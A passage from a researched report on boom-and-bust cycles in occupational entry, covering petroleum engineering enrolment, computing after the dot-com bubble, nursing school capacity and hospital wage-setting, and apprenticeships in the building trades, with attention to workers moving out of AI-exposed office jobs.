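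The evidence for limited options is the strongest, at least for adults, because it rests on decades of actual job moves in two countries. Shared news could plausibly explain students' choices since 2022, but researchers haven't separated its effect from that of the weak job market. None of the models and surveys described here measures copying, so there is little basis for saying that people leaving exposed work are copying one another.

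A remedy for one cause of crowding can be useless or harmful for another. If the clerks are reacting separately to the same news, without knowing how many others are doing the same, telling them how many people are already in training will lead some to choose something else. If they are copying each other, that number may look like a recommendation and attract more of them. If they have few options, it will change little, and they need more courses they can afford or employers willing to train them. No remedy is needed if the county's hospitals will have 400 vacancies when the 300 clerks qualify, because there will be enough jobs for all of them.

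## Petroleum engineering and computing: two recorded booms and busts

Petroleum engineers look for oil and gas, design wells and work out how to get the most from a field. About 35,000 people worked in the occupation in the United States in 2013, and they usually enter it with a four-year degree in the subject. Student numbers have risen and fallen steeply, and a professor has counted them every year since 1992, so researchers can follow a boom and bust from the first pay rise to the last large graduating class. Computing had a boom and bust around 2001, and the best evidence from it is on the later earnings of people who joined at the peak.

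### Two oil booms

The first petroleum boom began in the 1970s, when construction of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline and oil exploration elsewhere raised demand for engineers. Bachelor's degrees peaked at 1,529 in 1983, nearly double the previous record of 779 in 1958, as JPT, the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, reported in 2019. Fewer than half of the roughly 35 college programmes in the subject survived the oil bust of the 1980s. Employers hired few new engineers over the next two decades, and by 2003 the number of degrees had fallen to 252.

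Around 2002 job openings began to outnumber graduates because the engineers of the 1970s boom were starting to retire. Oil prices then spiked in 2008, and new drilling methods made it profitable to extract oil from shale. According to *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets*, average starting pay in 2014 dollars rose from about $73,700 in 2008 to $91,300 in 2009 and $99,100 in 2013. In 2010 new petroleum engineers earned an average of $86,220, before adjusting for inflation, compared with $65,142 for chemical engineers, the next best paid.

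Students responded to pay. In the table, degree counts marked F come from the federal database of degrees that colleges report, as given in *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets*. Those marked S, and the enrolment figures, come from a yearly survey of department heads by Lloyd Heinze, a professor at Texas Tech University.

| Year | Bachelor's degrees | Undergraduates, autumn | Job market |
|---|---|---|---|
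| 1983 | 1,529 (S) | – | End of the first boom |
| 2003 | 252 (F) | – | Starting pay about $73,000 |
| 2008 | 521 (F) | – | Starting pay about $73,700 |
| 2011 | 1,030 (F) | – | Starting pay rising |
| 2014 | – | 11,474 | 95% of graduates find oil and gas jobs; oil price falls |
| 2015 | 1,383 (F) | 11,069 | Two-thirds find oil and gas jobs |
| 2016 | over 2,000 (S) | 8,712 | Oil falls to $26 a barrel |
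| 2017 | 2,550 or 2,615 (S) | 6,263 | Weak hiring |
| 2022 | 894 (S) | – | – |
| 2024 | 660 expected (S) | – | Companies compete for graduates |

The degree counts are inconsistent in places. *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets* gives 1,383 degrees for 2015 in one passage and 1,688 for the academic year 2014–15 in another, so part of the jump between 2015 and 2016 probably comes from the change of source. Heinze put the 2017 total at 2,550 in 2019 and at 2,615 in later reports. His survey now includes some foreign universities, so its recent totals may overstate the number of American graduates. These discrepancies don't change the overall pattern, in which degrees rose at least fivefold in twelve years and later fell by about three-quarters.

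The oil price fell in the second half of 2014, just as enrolment reached its record. A year later enrolment was only 4% lower. JPT's *Dramatic Enrollment Shifts Plague Petroleum Engineering Programs* (2018) put the lag between the fall in price and the fall in enrolment at two years. First- and second-year students leave or switch quickly when jobs disappear, but third- and fourth-year students mostly finish, probably because they have put so much into the degree. More than 2,000 students therefore graduated each year from 2016 to 2018, into an industry that had reported over 100,000 layoffs worldwide by February 2015.

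### What the official forecasts predicted

From 2002 to 2008, the Bureau of Labor Statistics predicted in successive editions of its careers handbook that employment of petroleum engineers would decline because most oil-producing areas of the country had already been explored. Students who chose another subject because of this forecast missed the best job market in a generation, although the Bureau did add in the 2002 edition that openings would probably exceed the small number of graduates.

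The forecast turned positive only after pay and enrolment had risen sharply. The 2014–15 edition predicted 26% growth between 2012 and 2022. The next edition predicted 10% growth between 2014 and 2024, and by then employment had fallen from 38,500 to 35,100 in two years.

The size of the error is easier to see in yearly openings. Growth of 26% on 38,500 jobs is about 1,000 new jobs a year. If 5% of engineers also leave each year, that adds about 1,900 openings, for a total of 2,900. This was more than the record graduating class, so even a student who knew how many others were enrolling would have found the forecast reassuring. The same calculation with the 10% forecast gives about 2,100 openings, fewer than the largest class. *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets* concludes that it is not clear whether experts or industry spokespeople predicted demand any better than the market did.

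### The oil price or the students' own numbers?

Petroleum engineering students who enrolled in the 2000s graduated to higher pay than they saw when they chose the field. Average starting pay was about $75,600 when the 2005 entrants enrolled and $91,300 when they graduated in 2009. Students who enrolled in 2009 graduated in 2013, when it was $99,100. Pay rose while the number of degrees doubled, so demand must have been growing faster than supply. This doesn't fit a cobweb cycle, in which so many students enroll during a shortage that pay has fallen by the time they graduate.

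The classes that were disappointed enrolled from about 2011 to 2014 and graduated after the oil price had fallen. Students who relied on current pay did better than they expected for years and then worse, and both changes match movements in the price of oil. Degrees peaked in 1958, 1983 and 2017, much further apart than the 13 years or so that a cobweb swing takes for a four-year degree. The second boom began partly because engineers hired in the 1970s and 1980s were retiring, which is closer to the slow echo of a large class than to a cobweb.

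Student numbers still made the glut worse. Two professors at Texas A&M University warned of it in 2013, when oil was expensive and nearly all their graduates had job offers. National first-year enrolment had risen by 55% in a single year, from 1,388 to 2,153, and they expected more than 2,000 graduates a year before long. A March 2015 survey went to thirteen department heads, and three of the four who answered thought that universities had expanded too far. Heinze told JPT that even with oil still at $100 a barrel, colleges were on course to produce more graduates than the industry could employ.

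These opinions come from people whose lecture halls were overflowing, and the forecast of 2,900 openings a year is evidence against them. But mechanical and chemical engineers compete for the same openings, so petroleum graduates could never have expected to fill them all. Most likely, the fall in the oil price caused the bust, and the students already in training deepened it and prolonged it until about 2018. Without that fall, there would probably have been a smaller glut or a few years of flat pay.

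### From glut to shortage

Enrolment then fell far enough for employers to run short. In 2018 Heinze expected too few graduates by 2020, and a year later he projected only 400 degrees in 2022. The pandemic then cut demand for fuel, and colleges in his survey awarded 894 degrees in 2022, more than twice his projection. Most of the class of 2024 had jobs lined up well before graduation, and some had several offers, according to JPT's *More Students Going Into Petroleum Engineering Programs*.

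This looks like the second half of a cobweb, but the shortage was mild. In 2023 JPT's *US Petroleum Engineering Graduation Rates Keep Falling* reported that professors were puzzled that enrolment had not risen as usual when oil prices returned to $100, and that oil companies were not complaining about the small graduating classes. Companies were putting profits ahead of growth, and the largest were willing to hire mechanical and chemical engineers and train them. When employers can easily substitute other workers, a small class raises pay less, which weakens the swing. Students also had other well-paid choices and had heard for years that oil had no future.

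The bust also reduced the supply of experienced engineers. Miskimins, who heads the petroleum engineering department at the Colorado School of Mines and is the 2026 president of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, writes in *Energizing Tomorrow* that many of those who graduated between 2006 and 2020 have left the industry. Their departure helped to clear the surplus, but companies that now want engineers with ten years' experience cannot get them by admitting more students.

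Students have begun to return to petroleum engineering. Hart Energy reported that first-year numbers at 22 universities around the world rose from 535 in 2022 to 745 in 2024, still far below the 2015 peak of 3,206. At Texas A&M, the number of undergraduates in the field fell to 287 in spring 2023, according to Lee's presentation *What's Going On in Petroleum Engineering Education?*, and had recovered to 477 by fall 2025, according to the university.

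JPT reported that employers surveyed in late 2025 expected to offer petroleum engineers in the class of 2026 an average of $100,750, the most of any engineering subject. After inflation, that is more than a fifth below the 2013 peak. In JPT's *From Classroom to Oil Patch*, Miskimins calculated that the official forecast for 2022 to 2032 implies about 1,200 openings a year, twice the number of graduates. But the industry is shrinking in Texas, its largest state. KTRH's *Texas Oil and Gas Exploration Jobs Are Seeing a Decline* (2026) reports fewer than 200,000 such jobs, down from over 300,000 in September 2014, with more than 3,000 lost in 2026. Starting pay is high partly because few people are graduating, and it may fall if classes grow large again.

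### Computing after the dot-com boom

In the late 1990s investors put large sums into internet and telecommunications companies, which used the money to hire skilled people at high wages. Hombert and Matray (2019), in *The Long-Term Consequences of the Tech Bubble on Skilled Workers' Earnings*, used French employers' mandatory payroll reports to follow people who took their first skilled job at 30 or younger. The share who started in information and communication technology (ICT) rose from 17.5% to 31% during the boom of 1998 to 2001, then dropped to 19%.

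The share nearly doubled in about three years, too quickly for many students to have chosen a long degree in response, so most of the newcomers must already have been studying, or have finished, when the boom began. ICT firms could hire graduates with general technical or business training, so entry rose much faster than in petroleum engineering, and then fell just as fast.

Those who joined during the boom started on 5% more than similar people who began in other sectors in the same years. This advantage disappeared between 2003 and 2005, depending on the version of the analysis, and by 2015 they earned about 6% less. Over the first fifteen years, they earned about €18,000, or 4%, less in total. Pay growth was lower by a similar amount among the most and the least successful, so big gains for a few did not offset the losses of the rest.

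An influx of weaker workers during the boom doesn't seem to explain the loss, because people who joined ICT between 1994 and 1996, before the boom could have drawn anyone in, also ended up 6% to 7% behind. Lay-offs don't explain it either, because almost all of the relative decline happened within jobs. Hombert and Matray (2020) add in *Beware of tech bubbles* that even those who never lost a job fell behind. A permanent decline of the whole sector is also unlikely, since people who entered ICT between 2003 and 2005 started slightly behind their peers and had caught up by 2015.

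Hombert and Matray think the workers' skills went out of date. Only people who had started in technical jobs lost out, while managers in the same sector did not, and the losses were larger in firms with a higher proportion of engineers. In 2019 they called this evidence suggestive. The latest version, *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation* (Hombert and Matray, 2026), attributes the losses to obsolescence rather than to the bust, and finds that investors' money went disproportionately to the firms whose workers later lost most.

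Crowding could still have played some part. Employers might not treat an engineer with fifteen years' experience and one with ten as interchangeable, in which case a glut would hurt the people who entered around the same time and spare later ones. If too many people had been competing for the same senior posts, members of the boom group would have been less likely to win promotion, but the economists found that they were not. Low pay among people who joined at a peak therefore does not prove that too many joined. A nurse's or electrician's skills probably date more slowly than a programmer's, so a rush into those jobs might do less lasting damage than this one did.

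Students turned away from computing after the dot-com bust and stayed away for years. In *Between the Information Economy and Student Recruitment*, Murtagh (2008) still described a recruitment crisis in the subject seven years after the crash, with universities using publicity and redesigned courses to try to fill their places. In the United States, Weinstein found that the number of bachelor's degrees responded to large local shocks, including the dot-com bust.

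Students who avoided computing after the bust may have misjudged the market as badly as those who had rushed in before it. The French entrants of 2003 to 2005 suffered no lasting loss of pay, and labour demand in the sector is generally thought to have been rising since the middle of that decade. A student who avoided computing in 2003 because the people just ahead of her were struggling would not have had the same experience. Students avoiding the subject in 2025 and 2026 could be making the same mistake, although the earlier bust came from a loss of funding rather than from a technology that could do the work.

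### How quickly colleges adjust

More applicants lead to more graduates only if colleges make room for them. In *Skills, Majors, and Jobs*, Conzelmann, Hemelt and colleagues (2023) estimated how much room colleges make, for 66 subjects at 1,681 American four-year colleges. They measured demand with online job advertisements from 2010 to 2017, weighted by where each college's graduates tend to live, so a boom in New York counts more for a college that sends many graduates there. To separate demand from other influences, they used national growth in industries that were already concentrated in particular places.

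When advertisements for a subject's graduates rose by 1% over five years, the number of degrees rose by about 1.3% over seven years, with a plausible range of 0.75% to 1.76%. The response was generally larger when colleges had longer to adjust. This elasticity measures the reaction to job advertisements rather than pay, and it includes the decisions of colleges as well as students, so it is not the same as the entry response in the cobweb model.

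The response varied widely around this average. Subjects that are expensive to teach did not respond at all, while the cheapest third had an elasticity of 1.4 and the middle third 2.3. Highly selective and research-intensive universities barely responded either. Engineering as a group had an elasticity of 0.92 because of its cheaper subjects, computing and engineering technology. Health subjects responded strongly, probably because of cheaper ones such as dietetics rather than nursing. Students who leave computing for a costly subject may therefore find that there are no places for them.

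Colleges met much of the extra demand by using lecturers outside the tenure system and by teaching larger classes. Light (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Student Demand and the Supply of College Courses*, using course catalogues from more than 450 universities. A 10% change in student demand for a subject changed the number of courses by 2.6% and the number of class sections by 6.0%. If 10% more students share 6% more sections, each section is about 4% larger. The two studies are therefore compatible, since colleges can graduate more people than their teaching capacity would suggest, partly by crowding classes.

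Many public universities had to accept any applicant who met the published requirements, so in fall 2013 the average petroleum engineering department had 46 undergraduates for each member of staff. At Penn State, enrolment rose from 184 in 2010 to 860 in 2014, and the department at one point had about 100 students per teacher. It decided in 2012 to require a minimum grade average and later raised it, but enrolment kept growing for two more years. When enrolment finally fell in 2015, the department head attributed the drop to the grade rule and not yet to the price of oil. The University of Texas at Austin had been receiving about 17 applications for each place. It could cap admissions, and it cut enrolment from 597 in 2011 to about 400.

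Limits like these protect graduates from a glut but also slow the response to a real shortage. Hart Energy quotes the head of the Texas A&M department, which awards almost a fifth of the country's petroleum engineering degrees, warning that his university and the University of Texas would struggle to expand quickly if demand surged. Extra funding helps somewhat. According to *Skill Substitution, Expectations, and the Business Cycle* (2026), Deming and Walters found that 10% more spending raised American college enrolment by only 3%.

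Colleges are even slower to shrink. Light found that course supply responds less when demand falls than when it rises, and less at public universities than at private ones. So a subject that loses students can keep much of its teaching capacity for a while, which would help computing departments if applicants return within a few years. Small subjects are less secure. The number of American campuses offering petroleum engineering fell from 35 to 20 by 2019, and closed programmes take time to reopen. Mississippi State University suspended its programme in 1995 and brought it back in 2014. In fall 2015, a year after the price of oil collapsed, it enrolled 67 students when it had expected 25.

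## Nursing: limited training places and hospital wage-setting

Petroleum engineering departments that had to admit every qualified applicant passed the oil boom on to the job market as a surplus of graduates. American nursing schools refuse tens of thousands of qualified applications a year, so the number of new nurses depends on how many people the schools can teach as well as on how many want to enrol. The cobweb model lets the entering class grow and shrink freely with pay. In nursing, a better rule is:

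entering class = qualified applicants or training places, whichever is smaller

While applicants are queuing for nursing school places, a change in pay affects the length of the queue but not the number of new nurses. Entry therefore swings less, unless schools add many places at once or the queue disappears.

### From application to first job

In fall 2025, 998 schools offering a bachelor's or higher degree in nursing replied to a survey by the American Association of Colleges of Nursing (AACN). They received 821,491 applications and turned away 93,176 that met their requirements, according to AACN's *Schools of Nursing See Enrollment Increases Across Most Program Levels* (2026). Of those turned away, 75,255 were for entry-level bachelor's programmes, which train people who are not yet nurses. The number of qualified applications turned away fell from more than 78,000 in 2022 (Becker's Hospital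 Review, *BSN program enrollment fell last year, ending 20-year growth streak*) to 65,766 in 2023 (Becker's Hospital Review, *66,000 qualified nursing applications turned down amid faculty shortages*), then rose by 42% from 2023 to 2025.

The figure of 93,176 counts refused applications rather than people. Someone who applies to five schools and gets into one can add four refusals to the count even though she is studying nursing. The count also leaves out community colleges that offer only an associate degree. Nobody knows how many people wanted to become nurses in 2025 and found no place anywhere, but among applicants to the surveyed schools the number must be far below 93,176.

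AACN's list of reasons schools give for refusing qualified applicants begins with a lack of clinical placements. Students usually do these placements in a hospital, supervised by a working nurse called a preceptor. Even if a college can fit more people into its lectures, it can't make a hospital take more students, and a ward that is short of nurses has fewer free to supervise.

Nursing schools are also short of teachers. AACN's *Nursing Faculty Shortage Fact Sheet* reports 1,588 vacant full-time posts at 863 schools, or 7.2% of the total, and four in five of these require or prefer a doctorate. A professor of nursing with a master's degree earns $82,762 on average, while the median for nurses in advanced clinical roles is $134,920, so hospitals and clinics that raise pay to fill vacancies may draw away people who could train more nurses. The share of teachers aged 65 or over rose from 16.9%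 in 2017 to 34.2% in 2024. If schools filled every vacant post and increased enrollment in proportion, they could teach about 8% more entry-level bachelor's students, or some 22,000 across all years of the course, but they would still have to find clinical placements for them.

Schools add places, but slowly. Enrolment in entry-level bachelor's programmes grew in nine of the ten years from 2016 to 2025, and the yearly changes AACN reports add up to growth of about 46%. In 2025 enrolment rose by 7.6%, to 283,303, while applications rose by 17.1%.

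The licensing exam after training has no quota, so it excludes people who fail but doesn't cap the number who pass. A licence doesn't guarantee a job, because hospitals often want experience that new graduates lack. Hospitals account for 59% of registered nurses' jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

### Shortages, recoveries and jobless graduates

Employers have reported shortages of nurses almost continuously since the Second World War (Staiger, Spetz and Phibbs 2010, *Is There Monopsony in the Labor Market*). The table shows how entry and vacancies have changed. The counts of young nurses come from Auerbach, Buerhaus and Staiger (2011), *Registered Nurse Supply Grows Faster Than Projected Amid Surge In New Entrants*, and are full-time equivalents, in which a part-time nurse counts as half. The 2001 vacancy rate comes from Buerhaus, Auerbach and Staiger (2009), *The Recent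 Surge In Nurse Employment*, and the latest rates come from AACN's *Fact Sheet* on the nursing shortage. The California vacancy rates come from Bates, Keane and Spetz (2012), *Survey of Nurse Employers in California*. The California figures on new nurses come from CINHC's *Study Shows Transition to Practice Programs Get Nurses Employed* and from HealthImpact (2017), as CINHC was later named.

| Year | Nurses aged 23–26 | Hospital posts vacant | Newly licensed nurses in California |
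|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | over 190,000 | – | – |
| 1991 | under 110,000 | – | – |
| 2001 | – | 13% | – |
| 2002 | 102,000 | – | – |
| 2009 | about 165,000 | – | – |
| 2010 | – | 6.8% (California) | – |
| 2011 | – | 3.2% (California) | 43% had not found a post |
| 2016 | – | – | 84.7% in a first nursing job |
| 2024 | – | 9.6% | – |
| 2025 | – | 8.6% | – |

The number of young nurses fell after 1979, partly because other careers opened to women and partly because people began to enter nursing later in life. Hospitals began reporting a shortage in 1998. In 2001, when the shortage was worst, they had about 126,000 unfilled nursing posts, and many hospitals closed wards. Forecasters expected a shortfall of 400,000 nurses, or 20%, by 2020.

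The recovery began before any new students could have qualified. *New Signs Of A Strengthening U.S. Nurse Labor Market* (2004) attributes it to higher pay, high unemployment elsewhere and recruitment campaigns. Hospitals added 184,000 full-time-equivalent nurses in 2002 and 2003. Older women accounted for a large share of the growth in 2003, and most of them had probably qualified years before. Nursing has this reserve because many licensed nurses work part-time or not at all. About 70% of nurses are married, and some return to work or take more shifts when their spouses lose jobs or fear losing them. Buerhaus and colleagues found that from 1981 to 2008, hospital employment of nurses grew by 5.3% a year when the economy was weak and by only 1.0% when it was strong.

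The forecasts and campaigns brought in students. *Will the RN Workforce Weather the Retirement of the Baby Boomers* (Auerbach, Buerhaus and Staiger, 2015) reports that enrolment in nursing schools doubled. The number of nurses aged 23 to 26 rose by 62% between 2002 and 2009. Many of the new nurses graduated into the recession that began in December 2007. Hospitals added 243,000 nurses in 2007 and 2008, the largest two-year increase since records began in 1973, but much of the increase came from people who already had licences. Older nurses also stayed on. HMP Global Learning Network's *RNs' Delayed Retirement Boosts US Nursing Supplies, Study Finds* (2014) reports that from 1991 to 2012, 24% of nurses working at age 50 were still working at 69, compared with 9% in the previous two decades.

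New graduates had few openings left. Californian schools had more than doubled their output since 2002, to over 10,000 graduates a year, but Bates and colleagues estimated that hospitals would have room for about 4,800 of them in 2012. Only 11.6% of the vacancies hospitals reported were for new graduates. DailyNurse's *New Nurses Fight to Find Work* describes a 2011 national survey in which 36% of graduates had no job four months after leaving school. Graduates without jobs may have been more willing to answer, which would exaggerate the problem, but the Californian employers' own estimates also suggest that jobs were scarce. By 2016 the difficulty had mostly passed. Three-quarters of newly licensed Californian nurses who had jobs had found them within three months.

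This sequence only partly resembles a cobweb. A shortage attracted students who graduated into a surplus, but the recession explains much of that surplus, and forecasts of shortage probably attracted students as much as pay did. In a cobweb, joblessness among the 2011 graduates would also have deterred later students and caused a shortage around 2015. Instead, nursing schools still had more applicants than places, which kept classes full, and enrolment continued to grow. In petroleum engineering, a similar glut would have shrunk classes.

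The pandemic caused another scare about the supply of nurses. Some nurses left, but the total number still rose by 9.4% between 2020 and 2024, according to *State of US Health Care Workforce 2025* (2025) from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that forecasts the supply of health workers. David Auerbach, in ASRN's *RN Workforce Rebounds After Steep Pandemic Drop*, warned that reports produce "scary sounding headlines" when they count the nurses who leave but not those who join.

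### Why hospitals leave posts unfilled

Nurses' pay rose only slightly faster than pay overall in the year to May 2025, although hospitals short of nurses could be expected to raise pay until they filled their vacancies. The median registered nurse earned 4.2% more than a year earlier, while the median for all workers rose by 3.0%, so nurses' relative pay rose by little more than 1%. Roughly one in eleven hospital nursing posts was vacant at the time.

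Some vacancies are unavoidable because replacing nurses takes time. Each year 17.6% of hospital nurses leave their jobs, and AACN reports that finding an experienced replacement takes 56 to 102 days. If every departure left a post empty for that long, 2.7% to 4.9% of posts would be vacant at any time, which is a third to a half of the actual vacancy rate. Hospitals' market power may explain part of the rest.

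An employer with *monopsony power* can set pay instead of accepting a market rate, because few workers leave when it pays a little less and few come when it pays a little more. Nurses may prefer a hospital near home, with colleagues they know and shifts that suit their families. Suppose a hospital pays 500 nurses $45 an hour, and a 10% raise would attract only 1% more. It could hire five more nurses by paying everyone $49.50, but its wage bill would rise from $22,500 to about $25,000 an hour. Each new nurse would add about $500 an hour to the bill, so the hospital would rather leave the posts vacant. It would still hire more nurses at $45, so it can truthfully report a shortage for years.

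The strength of this power depends on how many more nurses a hospital attracts by raising its own pay. This is hard to measure because hospitals usually raise pay for reasons that also affect how many nurses they want. Staiger and colleagues found a case in which a law changed pay. Until 1991, Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals paid nurses on a national scale that ignored most local differences. Their starting pay in San Francisco was $14.00 an hour when other hospitals there paid $16.30, while in Milwaukee it was $11.65 when others paid $11.20. The new law tied each VA hospital's pay to the local market, so pay rose substantially in places like San Francisco and was frozen where the VA already paid more. The law also funded the extra wages, so the hospitals could fill their vacancies.

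The economists compared 155 VA hospitals with 1,179 others within 60 miles of one, before and after the change. A hospital that raised its pay by 10% relative to its two nearest competitors gained about 1% more nurses, an elasticity of about 0.1. Their six estimates ranged from 0.02 to 0.19, and none was clearly different from zero. When the nearest VA hospital raised pay by 10%, hospitals within 15 miles raised theirs by about 1.8%, and those more than 30 miles away by about 0.5%. Where the VA had paid above the market and therefore didn't change its wages, its neighbours didn't respond, which makes it more likely that the law caused the other hospitals' pay rises.

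Earlier economists had found much less market power. Sullivan put the elasticity at 1.26 after one year and 3.85 after three, and Hansen, using almost the same method for California, put it at between 29 and 56. Staiger and colleagues argue that both methods were biased upwards, partly because they relied on changes in the number of days patients spent in hospital, which hospitals were themselves reducing. The choice of estimate matters a great deal. The extra cost of one more nurse is the wage multiplied by (1 + 1/elasticity), which gives these results for a wage of $45 an hour:

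| Estimate | Elasticity | Hourly cost of one more nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Staiger and colleagues, over two years | about 0.1 | $495 |
| Sullivan, after one year | 1.26 | $81 |
| Sullivan, after three years | 3.85 | $57 |
| Hansen, California | 29–56 | $46–47 |

The first figure can't hold in the long run, since no hospital employs nurses who are worth eleven times their pay. It applies to the first year or two, before nurses have time to move or sign contracts elsewhere, and the evidence is more than thirty years old. Hospitals can probably hold pay down for a few years, but not indefinitely. Pay rose during the shortage after 1998, which helped to end the shortage.

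A slow rise in pay weakens the cobweb cycle further. If pay barely moves during a shortage, students who judge by pay have little reason to rush in, so fewer of them qualify at the same time later. When nurses are plentiful, hospitals can stop raising wages and hire fewer graduates instead of cutting pay. In 2009, Buerhaus and colleagues expected real pay to be flat and new graduates to struggle to find work. Someone considering nursing would therefore learn more about a coming glut from graduates' job searches than from pay.

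### What happens when office workers apply

Suppose a region has 20,000 nurses, 5% of whom leave each year, and its schools have 1,000 places a year. Every student becomes a nurse, so the workforce is stable. Each year 1,250 eligible people apply for the first time, and half of those rejected reapply the next year, so eventually about 1,500 people compete for the 1,000 places. Then AI makes office work less secure, and an extra 500 office workers apply each year. The table shows the results if the number of places stays at 1,000 and if it rises to 1,500. It assumes that each 1% rise in the number of nurses lowers their pay by between 0.5% and 1%.

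| | Before | Places stay at 1,000 | Places rise to 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People applying each year | 1,500 | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| People refused each year | 500 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Chance of a place at each attempt | 67% | 40% | 75% |
| Nurses after five larger classes qualify | 20,000 | 20,000 | about 22,300 |
| Pay | – | unchanged | 6–11% lower |

If the number of training places is fixed, the arrival of office workers doesn't lower existing nurses' pay, but applicants wait longer to get in. If schools chose at random, someone who kept applying would need two and a half attempts on average instead of one and a half, which would add a year to a four-year training lag. If there are more places, more people become nurses and patients get more care, but all nurses earn less than before.

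With two and a half applicants for each place, nursing schools can admit only those with the best grades, so a 30-year-old secretary who meets the published requirements may never get in, however often she applies. Waiting may not help either. Del Coro (2026), in *Nursing Schools Turned Away 93,176 Qualified Applicants Last Year*, warns that many schools re-rank their waiting lists in each admissions cycle, so a newcomer with better grades can overtake someone who has waited a year.

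Del Coro is a dean at a private career college, and the article responds to the queues by offering rejected applicants another way in. Private colleges can charge more when public ones are full, so their students pay higher fees because of the shortage and may borrow to cover them. These students would also be hurt more if their pay turned out lower than they expected. Private colleges also need clinical placements and teachers, though, and if they take these from public schools, they add little to the total number of training places.

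Expanding training places can lead to a surplus of workers, as projections for nurse practitioners suggest. Nurse practitioners are registered nurses with a graduate degree who can diagnose patients and, in many states, prescribe medicines. Enrollment in the practice doctorate, one of the main routes to advanced roles, grew from 70 students in 2003 to 44,976 in 2025, according to AACN. The number of nurse practitioners rose by 38.5% between 2020 and 2024. HRSA's *Nurse Workforce Projections, 2023-2038* (2025) projects that their supply will exceed demand by 26% in 2028 and 75% in 2038.

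The projected surplus of about 329,000 nurse practitioners is unlikely to appear in full, because HRSA assumes that people will keep graduating at past rates even as jobs become scarce. Nurse practitioners might also do some of the work of doctors, but the surplus is more than twice the shortage of 141,160 doctors that HRSA expects in 2038. Yet Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) lists nurse practitioner as the fastest-growing occupation in official job projections. A student who looked only at job growth would find the occupation very attractive and miss how many others are training for it.

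### Projections, and AI's reach into nurses' work

HRSA still projects a shortage of registered nurses, but expects it to shrink from 8% of demand in 2028 (267,330 full-time nurses) to 6% in 2033 and 3% in 2038 (108,960). The projections vary widely by place. In 2038, rural areas would lack 11% of the nurses they need and cities 2%, while California would be short by 22% and Wyoming would have a surplus of 79%. Auerbach told ASRN that the state models are "mostly guessing".

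The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects jobs but does not project shortages. Its August 2026 projections show 180,800 openings a year for registered nurses up to 2035, 89% of them to replace people who leave. The previous edition projected slightly more openings, at 189,100 a year.

HRSA's projections use data only up to 2023, and enrolment in entry-level bachelor's programmes has since grown by about 32,000 students. If enrolment stays at the 2025 level, a quarter of these extra students graduate each year, and 5% of the graduates leave each year, they would add about 65,000 nurses by 2038, more than half of the projected shortage. Schools could teach another 22,000 students if they filled their vacant posts, which would remove the rest. A modest inflow from office work could therefore turn the forecast shortage into a surplus, if schools had enough places.

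The nursing workforce reached 2.7 million in 2012, although forecasts made a decade earlier had put its peak at 2.2 million. Auerbach and colleagues attribute about half of their own forecasting error to people who entered nursing in their late twenties and thirties, and the rest to an unexpected surge of younger entrants. Adults who leave AI-exposed jobs for nursing would belong to the older group, which forecasters also failed to anticipate.

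AI could also change how many nurses hospitals need. Software could help with several of the ten typical duties in the Bureau's profile, such as recording symptoms, drafting care plans and analysing test results, but a person still has to give medicines and lift patients. This is why measures of exposure differ for nursing. Ahn and Carollo counted tasks that AI could help with and rated hospital nurses' exposure above average, while Fan counted only tasks that AI could do without a person and rated exposure low for licensed practical nurses, who have less training.

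Evidence of AI's effect on nursing jobs is still thin, and much of it is opinion. On the forecasting site Metaculus, one professional forecaster expects AI to handle routine digital paperwork and slightly reduce the growth in demand for nurses, but thinks an ageing population will increase demand by more. Another doubts that AI will materially harm nurses' jobs even within a decade.

HRSA projects a nursing shortage of 3% of demand in 2038, equivalent to about 22 minutes of a 12-hour shift. If AI cut every nurse's paperwork by that much time and hospitals used the savings to manage with fewer staff, the shortage would disappear without more graduates. Closing the shortage projected for 2028 would require saving nearly an hour per shift.

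Hospitals might let nurses spend the time AI saves with patients instead of employing fewer nurses. They have good reason to, because a study of more than 6.5 million patient records that AACN cites linked a cut of ten percentage points in the share of nursing staff who are registered nurses to 7% higher odds of dying in hospital. Their choice will probably depend on their budgets and state minimum-staffing rules. Hospitals may still be deciding when students who enrol in 2026 qualify in about 2030.

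## Skilled trades: apprenticeships tied to the building cycle

Apprentice electricians need a contractor who has work for them, whereas a college can teach engineering students even when nobody is hiring engineers. Employers therefore decide how many people can train for a trade, based mainly on the work they have now. Nursing schools limit entry too, but they kept growing through the last long recession. When building slows, employers offer fewer apprenticeships, and four or five years later the trade is short of the workers who would have filled them.

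A *registered apprenticeship*, one that meets federal standards, usually takes 8,000 hours of supervised paid work (four years full-time) and 576 hours of classes in the largest building trades, according to *The Hazards of Training* (Bilginsoy, 2003). Under national guidelines, apprentices start on half a qualified worker's wage and earn 90% of it by the last six months. Unions and groups of employers run some programmes jointly. The employers pay a fee into these for every hour worked, so the training budget falls when building activity falls. Employers run the other programmes alone. Many building workers learn informally on site instead of through an apprenticeship.

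Contractors tend to cut their intake of apprentices much more sharply than they cut their other staff. Suppose a region's contractors employ 100 apprentice electricians, and each year 25 finish and 25 start. If work falls by 10% and contractors want only 90 apprentices, they take on 15 to join the 75 who remain, which is 40% fewer than usual. Four years later, 40% fewer electricians than usual qualify, even if building has fully recovered.

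The length of a slump also affects whether employers train apprentices. Brunello (2009), in *The effect of economic downturns on apprenticeships and initial workplace training*, starts from an employer's choice between training a worker now and hiring a skilled one later. In a short downturn, apprentices have less useful work to do, but the employer will still need skilled people when it ends. In a long one, the employer expects to need fewer skilled people and to find plenty looking for jobs, so it has less reason to train. In the few countries with evidence, the share of employees who are apprentices usually falls slightly in recessions. British engineering firms, however, laid off skilled men first in the Great Depression and kept the cheaper apprentices longer.

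### The bust after 2007

Shortly before the US housing crash, the Government Accountability Office's *Registered Apprenticeship Programs* (2005) reported that nearly 850,000 construction jobs would open between 2002 and 2012, with too few skilled workers to fill them. Instead, about 2 million design and construction jobs disappeared in the recession, according to an estimate quoted in NCCER's *Craft Workforce Development 2013 and Beyond* (2023), and many of the workers left the industry for good.

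The table shows how apprenticeships changed, using data from the U.S. Department of Labor's *Registered Apprenticeship National Results*. The data cover every occupation, but the ten with the most apprentices in 2012 were all building trades.

| Fiscal year | New apprentices | Completed | Active apprentices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 140,052 | 63,037 | 405,269 |
| 2006 | 188,006 | 58,109 | 449,897 |
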